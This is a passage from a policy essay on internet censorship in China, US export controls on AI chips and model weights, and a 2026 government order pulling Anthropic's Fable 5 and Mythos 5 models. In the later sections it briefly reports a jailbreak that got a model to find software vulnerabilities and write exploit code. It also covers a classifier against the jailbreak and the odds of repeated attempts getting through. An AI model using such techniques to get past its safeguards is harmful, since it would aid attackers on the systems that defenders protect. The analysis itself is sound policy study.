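On the day of the block, the number of Twitter accounts created from the mainland rose by more than 600 per cent, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. Blocked political pages on the Chinese-language Wikipedia had about 160,000 more views that day than in the preceding week. They included pages on the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, which was not directly related to the news from Hong Kong.

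The protests themselves do not seem to explain the rise in mainland Twitter use. They began on 26 September, but the jump came only on the 29th. Twitter use did not jump similarly in Hong Kong, where people had more reason to follow the protests and Instagram remained open.

Nearly 80 per cent of the accounts that new users first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes. Most had not come for politics, but some stayed long enough to become interested in other things. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, the people discussing him on Twitter included about three times as many who had joined in the week after the block as Roberts and Hobbs expected from normal sign-up numbers. About six times as many people as usual had joined that week, so each was less likely than an ordinary new user to discuss him, but the block still enlarged the political audience.

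### Does inconvenience explain the Firewall's success?

If Roberts is right that Chinese censorship works mostly through friction and distraction, small obstacles should keep most people from banned information in normal times, and the Firewall should become less effective when people suddenly have a strong reason to get around it.

The Instagram block fits this prediction. Users had the same VPNs available a day earlier but no reason to use them. The coronavirus outbreak provides another test, this time without the government first blocking a popular service. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and Roberts, 2022) found that the crisis led more people to get round the Firewall, and that they also looked up sensitive subjects unrelated to the disease.

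Not every event had that effect. In the Beijing experiment, students who had the tool but no encouragement did not spend more time on foreign sites when there was more sensitive news. The encouraged students did, because they had already learned where to look. News of a distant scandal apparently did not create the habit, whereas losing Instagram or facing an epidemic affected people's daily lives.

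The experiment is harder to reconcile with a simple version of the friction argument, because many students ignored the tool even after Chen and Yang removed nearly all the cost and trouble of using it. Past friction may have reduced present demand, since the students had grown up with Chinese websites and a year and a half without friction could not easily undo that. This explanation probably reconciles the two findings best, though the experiment did not test how the students' preferences had formed.

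There is less evidence that distraction works. Government workers write vast numbers of distracting posts, which shows how much effort the state puts into distraction. It does not show how many readers would otherwise have looked for banned news. Fear matters more than surveys of ordinary users suggest, because journalists and VPN sellers face prison, and their caution reduces what everyone else can find.

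The government seems content to keep evasion rare. Chen and Yang report that it temporarily shut off cheaper VPNs during sensitive periods such as the annual meeting of the national legislature. They infer that it could disrupt many more VPNs but holds back because businesses need them. After the Instagram block, users reported growing trouble with VPNs from November 2014, and in January 2015 the authorities reportedly upgraded the Firewall. Roberts and Hobbs can't prove that this was a response to the new VPN users, though such a response would have made sense.

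The authorities seem to have handled Google more carefully. They slowed its services for several years before blocking them fully in 2014, which gave people time to move to Chinese alternatives. A gradual block is probably much more effective than a sudden one, but it is too slow for a government that needs to stop pictures of a protest from spreading immediately.

### What the filter costs science and trade

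The filtering also hinders researchers. China blocks Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and the Firewall also blocked the main site of Docker, a tool programmers use to package software. In March 2017 Luo Fuhe, a vice-chairman of China's main political advisory body, complained publicly that slow and restricted access to foreign websites was hurting research, and that some scientists were buying software to get around the Firewall. The ministry had begun its campaign against such software two months earlier.

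The filtering also loses foreign companies customers. The sites blocked during Chen and Yang's study included 12 of the world's 100 most visited, and the US government listed the filtering as a trade barrier in 2016. In a survey that year by the American Chamber of Commerce in China, 79 per cent of members said that internet censorship hurt their business. Firms unhappy about the Firewall were probably more willing to complain, and the survey did not measure how much money firms lost. Chinese firms gained some of the lost business, since they could grow without competition from Google or Facebook.

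A large company can pay for a licensed line, but a small exporter may not be able to afford one. Henan's broad rules created another problem for such firms. On the days when the province blocked every Australian commercial site in the test, a local supplier could have lost access to its Australian customers' websites for no obvious political reason.

### Why China could make it work

The state controlled the international lines, so it could install the filter in relatively few places. Filtering began when few Chinese people were online. The Firewall has operated since 2003, according to Chen and Yang, so most users never had an open internet to give up. People reacted very differently to losing Instagram, which they already used.

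China's market was also large enough to support domestic replacements for blocked foreign services. In 2017 the ten most visited websites in China were all domestic, compared with four of the top ten in Hong Kong, five in Taiwan and three in South Korea. A smaller country that blocked the same services might leave its citizens without comparable alternatives, giving them a stronger reason to buy a VPN.

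Chinese platforms also limit the spread of news that people read through a VPN. Companies that run social networks are liable for their users' posts, so they filter keywords and delete messages on the government's behalf. This makes it hard to share a banned article with thousands of people on WeChat, the country's main messaging app. Much of the news has to spread through private conversation, which was slow in the Beijing dormitories.

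## What the precedents imply for AI chips

The supply of advanced AI chips depends on a few companies, much as China's internet traffic passes through a few points where the state filters it. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and both Nvidia and its main American competitor, AMD, rely on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. TSMC buys the machines that print the finest circuits from a single Dutch company, ASML. The United States can therefore control the supply with the help of a few firms and friendly governments, far fewer than CoCom needed.

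The chips are also expensive. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by the end of October 2026, sellers on mainland China's unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. That was about three times the price a year earlier, when a server already cost nearly $40,000 per chip. Ion Bugan could afford a second typewriter and bury it in his garden, but hardly anyone buys an AI server without the backing of a company or university.

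Nobody can copy a chip the way people copied PGP, so a smuggler has to move each chip physically. To build a cluster of 100,000 chips, he would need to get 12,500 eight-chip servers across a border. At $300,000 each, the servers would cost $3.75 billion.

Anyone running AI chips in large numbers also has to power them. Nvidia rates its 2022 H100 chip at up to 700 watts. If cooling and other equipment double that, 100,000 chips draw about 140 megawatts, as much as more than 100,000 American homes. A power company would notice a customer using that much electricity. Malaysia plans to use this by requiring data centres to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

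### From the 2022 rules to the H200

The October 2022 controls covered chips above certain performance levels. Nvidia designed versions for China just below those levels, and the Commerce Department tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then made a weaker chip, the H20. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran 2026), a memo from an American think tank, cites an estimate that the H20 is one-sixth as powerful as the H200.

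In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the next month the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity that went to American customers, and that the chips had to pass through the United States, where they were tested and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff.

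Tang and Tran report an estimate that Chinese buyers could have bought just under a million H200s on these terms, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. If that estimate was calculated from the 50 per cent limit, American customers were buying about two million H200s.

Few of the chips reached China, because Beijing held them back. A Reuters report carried by CNA said about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to check. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of the H200 and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $30,000 a chip, that would be 80,000 chips, so the stockpile must have built up over several quarters or included chips that Nvidia had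 not yet counted as sold. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped these shipments.

Washington was tightening the rules again by then. Besides the limits on remote access, the November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Department considers likely routes for diversion. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports, according to National Law Review. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and that he could accept selling it none, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

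### How many chips get through

Nobody has published a reliable count of smuggled chips. Nvidia says that the diversion found by authorities and journalists is "insignificant" compared with the computing power China already has. But Nvidia's business depends on exports, and its statement doesn't cover undetected smuggling. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes smuggling as reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore as alleged grey markets.

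In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. If the charges are true, one group moved goods worth slightly more than Nvidia's licensed sales to China in a quarter. At $300,000 a server, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 servers, or 67,000 chips. That is a substantial number, though far less than the million H200s the government was prepared to license.

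Investigators are also looking at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and says it complies with the export rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that American officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing denies having tried to spy on Huang. He resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied for his return.

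Prices give some idea of how well the controls work. Sellers in mainland China were asking more than 20 million yuan, about $3 million, for servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell there. Buyers with enough money can evidently get them, but the price suggests that smugglers bring in far fewer than Chinese companies want. The rise in H200 prices is weaker evidence of the controls' effect, because Beijing's own restrictions also made those chips scarce.

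### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. Its March 2026 text would let the Commerce Department choose among methods that include inspections, written assurances from companies and signals from the chips.

In the usual design for location checks, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip answers using a secret key built into it, so no other machine can answer in its place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is therefore at most 500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer.

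Tang and Tran estimate that early versions of the method can locate a chip to within a few hundred miles. That is enough to tell Texas from Shanghai, but a chip in Hanoi, about 100 miles from the Chinese border, might appear to be in China. They see the method as a way to choose which chips to investigate, especially those that stop responding.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this, but its later actions support his account. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip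 export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will require some foreign AI cloud companies to use its own tracking tool, which already covers more than 100,000 chips. Three security companies that endorsed the bill also have a commercial interest in it, because they develop location technology.

One weakness of the inspection option is that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the incriminating machines first, much as the Bugans in Romania showed the police only their registered typewriter. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits. Surprise visits would make evasion harder.

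With AI chips, unlike typewriters, officials would not depend on owners to declare what they have, because the maker can record each chip and its first buyer. But this record goes out of date as chips change hands, just as a printer company's customer database does.

By December the Senate had put the Chip Security Act into its version of the annual defence bill. It had also added the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the MATCH Act, which would compel allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported on 3 December that Congress was still considering them.

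### Have the controls held China back?

Chinese companies behave as if they are short of computing power. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are less powerful but allowed under the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. They probably would not have ordered so much weaker hardware if they could easily have bought the best. Even Chatham House, which argues that export controls will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

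Critics point instead to what those companies have achieved. The developer DeepSeek released a highly competitive open-weight model at a much lower price than its American rivals, which Chatham House attributes to better memory management and synthetic training data. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with 5G, the mobile standard that American controls were supposed to deny it. Lewis adds that for decades the United States hoped to keep China two generations behind in chips, but did not succeed.

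DeepSeek's success does not show that the controls had no effect, because it would presumably have done better still with more chips. If an American developer has five times the computing power of a Chinese one, and both adopt a method that halves the computing needed to train a model, the American developer keeps its fivefold advantage. But the Chinese developer can now train a model that previously required more computing power than it had. Efficiency gains therefore undermine a control meant to keep China below some fixed level of capability much more than one meant to preserve an American lead.

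The effect on China's chip industry is harder to judge. Huang argued that keeping American companies out would help Chinese chipmakers, and Trump has said that China will make its own chips if America does not sell them. Events in 2026 count against the idea that sales would keep China dependent. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing made some approvals conditional on buying domestic chips, in a 70:30 ratio, and conclude that the H200 decision had not visibly altered China's push for self-sufficiency.

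Critics of the controls can reply that they had already pushed China to make its own chips in 2022, when Beijing learned that Washington could cut off its supply. Nobody can test this, since China had wanted its own chip industry long before then. Chinese companies absorb foreign technology much better than Soviet factories did, so the American controls will probably gain less time than CoCom did for the same effort. But Beijing has left hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong, so it evidently does not consider the shortage an emergency.

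### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by renting time on a cluster in another country. Tang and Tran call this the path of least resistance for companies that can't buy the hardware. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that export controls did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the customer.

The November 2026 rule changed this by controlling the hardware. Without a licence, a data centre may supply Chinese companies with computing power equal to about 750 H100s or H200s. Exporters also need a licence if they know a data centre will exceed that limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the abandoned Biden rule would have let exporters ship more than twice as much without a licence. The law firm also doubts that the department has the legal authority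 for every part of the new rule, because Congress has not passed the bill to extend export controls to cloud services. Nvidia now supports giving the rule an explicit basis in law.

A data centre operator has a role like that of the clerk in a Soviet copying room. The operator has better tools, since it already meters each customer's use for billing and can cut off access at once. But the clerk gained little by breaking the rules, while the operator earns money from every customer it accepts. The Commerce Department tries to offset this by holding anyone who possesses the hardware responsible, even an operator that did not import it. If an operator can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, its suppliers must assume that it is breaking the rule.

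The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), but Nvidia's interim chief executive said it would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting for chips. Tighter limits on renting chips may also increase smuggling, since a company that can't rent them has more reason to buy them.

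### How low the threshold has to go

A developer can avoid a limit on cluster size by splitting the work across smaller clusters. Lewis describes how buyers in the 1990s got around American limits on powerful computers by combining weaker chips that the rules did not cover. Members of the working group behind Tang and Tran's memo suggested that if a developer could divide a job among ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower. That would lower the November rule's threshold from 750 chips to 75.

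Better algorithms have the same effect over time. If the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a job that takes 750 chips today will take 250 next year, 83 the year after and about 9 in four years. A regulator would then have to license single servers to keep covering the same capability. The actual rate is uncertain, but a slower one only delays the problem. If the computing needed halved each year, the job would take about 12 chips after six years.

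For now, 750 chips are few by the standards of frontier AI. Running continuously at 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, they would do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and take a little over a year to reach 10²⁵, the amount of training computation above which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

Lowering the threshold greatly increases the number of places an inspector might have to visit. The table assumes, for illustration, that the world has ten million H100-class chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts including its share of other equipment. For each cluster size, it gives the largest number of clusters these chips could form and an earlier control or technology of roughly similar scale.

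| Smallest cluster covered | Most clusters possible | Power per cluster | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 100 | 140 megawatts | 53 printing presses in London, 1586 |
| 750 chips | 13,000 | 1 megawatt | 8,164 Soviet institutions with registered duplicating machines, 1942 |
| 75 chips | 133,000 | 105 kilowatts | 191,000 licensed radios in Norway, 1936 |
| 8 chips (one server) | 1.25 million | 11 kilowatts | 1.2 million radios in the Netherlands, 1943 |
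| 1 chip | 10 million | 1.4 kilowatts | 12 million radios in Germany, 1939 |

The real numbers of small clusters would be lower, because large companies own most of the chips. If nine chips in ten were in clusters of 100,000, the remaining million chips could form at most 1,300 clusters of 750, or 125,000 single servers. In 1942 the Soviet police carried out an average of about one inspection a year for each institution with a duplicating machine, so a state could easily inspect a thousand or so data centres. The German occupiers of the Netherlands, with far harsher methods, collected only about 70 per cent of the radios. If owners hid 30 per cent of 125,000 servers, they would be hiding 300,000 chips.

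Chip control probably becomes control of the installed base at a threshold somewhere between 75 chips and 8. A cluster of 75 still needs a dedicated room and about as much electricity as several dozen homes. A single eight-chip server can run in a small company or a university department, where an inspector would struggle to recognise it from outside. Lower thresholds would also affect different owners. Tang and Tran warn that they would mean more logging and identity checks for academic researchers and start-ups whose work is harmless.

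The table excludes graphics cards bought for gaming. There are far more than ten million of them, and officials would have as little chance of registering them all as of finding every typewriter. But they are a poor substitute for AI chips in training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and home internet connections are much too slow.

Foster wants the kind of control in the bottom row of the table, without sending inspectors to every owner. He plans to propose a law next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). His law would address a limit of the Chip Security Act, which could show that a chip was in the wrong country but could not switch it off.

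Such a check resembles the banknote detector in colour copiers, which stops only one kind of copy, but a faulty or malicious licence check could stop everything a data centre does. The flaw Matt Blaze found in the Clipper chip is a reason to expect flaws here too, and foreign customers would have reason to prefer chips that Washington could not turn off. The requirement would also not cover chips already in use, which could run without the check until their owners replaced them.

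## What the precedents imply for AI models and software

Foster's proposed licence check would control the chip. The model that runs on it is a file of numbers, called weights, that costs almost nothing to copy, so a state's chances of controlling a model depend largely on who has the file. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access over the internet.

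### Published weights, guarded weights and hosted models

Of the precedents, PGP is the most similar to published model weights, because one copy abroad is enough to supply everyone. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says that regulators cannot practically contain a model's distribution after its developer publishes it. But chip controls can still make the largest open-weight models harder to use, because those models need expensive chips, whereas PGP ran on an ordinary home computer.

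Weights that a company keeps to itself are more like the machine tools that CoCom tried to keep from the Soviet bloc, because few firms can make the best ones and those firms have their own reasons to guard them. But a machine tool wears out and needs spare parts, while a thief who copies the weights has the whole working model. One theft would be enough, just as a foreign radio station needed only one smuggled typescript to broadcast a text. The stolen copy would still lose value as developers released better models.

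People who use a hosted model over the internet have no file to copy or hide. The nearest precedent is the Soviet telephone system, where the authorities cut most of the automatic international channels without visiting any callers. An AI company can cut off its customers just as easily, or only some of them if it knows who they are.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

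The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. that Friday. According to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to get a licence before giving access to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not say why the restriction was necessary. The restriction applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

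Officials told Anthropic that they were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Hoefer mentions another explanation, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That account has a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, would not tell Congress whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

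Anthropic objected that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, something people who defend computer systems do every day. It said that if the government recalled every model with such a narrow weakness, developers could hardly release new ones. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a transparent process based on technical facts.

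Anthropic later reported that other models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, and that every model it tried, at least eight, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was testing a complaint about its own product, so it had an interest in the result. If the results are right, the order withheld capabilities that people abroad could already get from a downloadable model.

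### How the government lifted the order

*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Their foreign employees could use it too. But *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) notes that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. So for four days the public could not use Fable 5, the safer version, while selected organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

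Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

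Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to stop the technique in the Amazon report. It says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more innocent requests during ordinary coding. An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to get through. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. But Anthropic says what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, so it could notice someone who kept trying.

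### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Kessler told Congress that such a letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law supported the order. The letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied to all foreigners. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but the export bureau had earlier said that potential access to technology is not a release. Fable users see only the model's answers, never its weights. The essay argues that giving someone the weights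 probably would be a release, because they are essentially the working model.

The government could reply that a rival might train its own model on the answers to huge numbers of questions, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's legal authority plausible. He has suggested that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to make controlled goods. That theory could cover an answer about missile guidance, but it is a poor basis for banning a whole model.

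No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sued on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The Bernstein case over encryption code had also ended without a final ruling after the government relaxed its rules.

### Policy after the order

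Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to powerful models for review up to 30 days before release. A critic who supports oversight of AI complained in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the White House had said it was not imposing mandatory licensing and then used export controls to get around its own framework.

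In July, Kessler still called the voluntary system the current framework and said he expected more rules. He said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if companies did not follow the system. OpenAI had already limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not optimal. A voluntary system works much like licensing when companies expect an order if they don't take part. It also gives them less certainty than a statute would. England's Licensing Act, for example, specified how many presses a printer could own.

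A commentary in War on the Rocks blames the lack of a trusted, standard process for judging claims about jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed something close to one, written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the score for added ability would have been close to zero, which would have made the June order harder to justify. But a process that companies write for themselves has the same weakness as the Stationers' Company, which enforced the rules that suited its members.

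### The 2025 rule on weights

The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 was much more precise than the June letter. It would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. At the speed assumed earlier for a cluster of H100s, that much computing would take 100,000 chips about a month and 750 chips more than ten years. The rule would therefore have applied to very few developers.

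The Commerce Department's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule exempted all published model weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best published one. The department reasoned that a hostile government would not bother to steal a model weaker than one it could download. It also judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks at the time. As open models improved, more closed models would become exempt.

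After the Trump administration dropped the earlier rule, the chip rule of November 2026 formally removed the category for model weights from the control list, according to Holland & Knight. At the end of 2026, the United States therefore had published rules controlling exports of advanced chips but none for the models that run on them, though it could still restrict a company's exports by sending it a letter.

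### Free speech and published weights

The exemption for published models followed an older principle that export rules generally do not cover information that is already public. According to the Harvard essay, this protects First Amendment values. If the government required a licence to publish weights, it would probably face a lawsuit like Bernstein's, since it would be deciding in advance what Americans could publish.

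The encryption cases do not settle whether courts would let the government restrict the publication of model weights. The Sixth Circuit protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read billions of weights and follow an argument, so the government could argue that weights are more like a machine than a text. Publishers could answer that researchers study weights to learn how models work, so publishing them also shares knowledge. Courts could plausibly protect publication for research but allow limits on weights with proven dangerous abilities, although no court has drawn that line.

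Even if the government won, its rule would bind only publishers subject to American law. China's Z.ai, which published its GLM-5.2 model on 13 June, would not need a US licence.

### How much delay a control could buy

A control on a closed model stops being useful once people can download an open model that does the same things. If such a model comes out six months after the closed one and the control starts after one month, the control is useful for at most five months.

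The lag depends on what one measures. In July 2024 the largest version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 scored slightly higher on a standard knowledge test than OpenAI's closed GPT-4 had at its release 16 months earlier. But such tests become too easy to separate strong models, and the comparison is two years old, which is a long time in AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote in July 2026 that the leading Chinese model families were at or near the frontier, which would make the lag a few months at most, but their figures measure usage rather than ability. Anthropic's test of Kimi K2.7 measures ability more directly. It suggests there was no lag for the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, but it is little evidence about harder attacks, where Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 is better than any other model.

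If open models lag by three to twelve months on harder tasks, a permanent ban on foreign access would keep people who rely on them that far behind. The delay would not grow as the ban continued, because open models would keep improving too. The ban of June 2026 lasted eighteen days, so it could not have delayed anyone by more than that.

A short delay can still help if defenders use it. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and programmers can fix 150 a month. If attackers get an equally good model after three months, programmers will have fixed 450 of the flaws by then. If it takes attackers six months, programmers will have fixed 900. This is the best argument for giving a model like Mythos 5 to trusted defenders first. In 1996, the National Research Council made a similar case for keeping some encryption controls, to give the intelligence agencies time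 to adapt.

A control might also lengthen the lag by making distillation harder. Anthropic says foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have used distillation to extract abilities from its models. A control might instead shorten the lag by sending customers and money to open models. No one has good evidence on which effect is larger, and an eighteen-day ban was probably too short to show either.

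### Rival lessons from encryption

After the June order, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said that Anthropic had brought it on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. He also said that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as the encryption controls of the 1990s, had generally failed (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). But Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* cites cryptography as a technology to which export control agencies successfully adapted their rules, and recommends that they do the same for AI models' answers.

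Both can point to real results. The encryption controls could not stop PGP, but they probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary software by several years. Girnus has the better comparison for published weights, since volunteers abroad can copy them as easily as they copied PGP. His comparison is weaker for a hosted model, because the American government could not have withdrawn PGP from people who already had it, while Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide within hours.

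Reddie suspects that access to a hosted model may be harder to regulate than software. The June order suggests that the difficulty depends on what the government wants. It was easy to switch a model off for everyone but impossible, at short notice, to switch it off only for foreigners. Just Security explains that the export rules may require a company to know where its users are and what passports they hold, but users can falsify their location and hide their identity. Anthropic could demand passports, as banks often do, but many customers might prefer a model that doesn't require them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products might also have to check who was using those products.

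Critics think the greater harm was lost trust. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that Z.ai timed the release of GLM-5.2, the day after the order, to appeal to customers worried about American controls. They say the same of an open model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a day later, and of Fugu Ultra, from the Japanese company Sakana. Z.ai could hardly have trained GLM-5.2 in a day, so the order might have affected its release and marketing, but not the decision to build it. Sakana's advertising, which promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", is better evidence. It shows that Sakana expected customers to care about the controls, but it doesn't show how many switched.

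Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI. In *Dangerous Technology For Americans Only* (2026), the developer Armin Ronacher asks why a model too dangerous for foreigners should be safe for Americans. But the French law professor Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern and that Europeans should not read it as a deliberate weapon against them. Still, a European company deciding whether to depend on an American model has reason to worry about another sudden ban, whatever the motive for this one.

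The order would have kept some of the people who build the American laboratories' best models from using them. Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the laboratories' engineers, because up to 70 per cent of the technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, to whom the order did not apply.

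### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

People arguing about AI models mostly compare them with encryption or nuclear weapons, and rarely with typewriters or photocopiers, whose lawful and unlawful uses were also hard to tell apart. A request to find flaws in a program can come from its owner or from an attacker, so Anthropic's new classifier has to block some honest programmers to stop a few attackers. A company that hosts a model can read the requests it receives, whereas the Romanian police could not see what people were typing.

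The comparison with typewriters and PGP fails most clearly for training. Phil Zimmermann could write an encryption program himself, but only a few companies can afford to train a leading AI model. A government can monitor those companies in a way that it could never monitor every programmer, but it loses this advantage once any of them publishes its weights. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, so Washington would also need Beijing's cooperation, and CoCom had trouble keeping even allies in line.

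The possible harm is also different. On the day the controls ended, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. Graylin and Rosenwasser reject the comparison with enriched uranium because hundreds of millions of people depend on commercial models. The danger depends largely on what a single user could do. If 1,000 people want to misuse a model and a control stops 99 per cent of them, ten remain. A government can ignore ten people with leaflets, but ten people who could each shut down a hospital network would be a serious threat.

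Greater danger makes even a few months' delay more valuable, but it also means a control has to keep out almost everyone, including the determined people the encryption rules never stopped. A ban on one company's model can do that only if the model offers attackers something that open models don't. Anthropic says the jailbreak behind the June order gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from open models. When Congress asked, Kessler cited the government's assessment without giving its findings.
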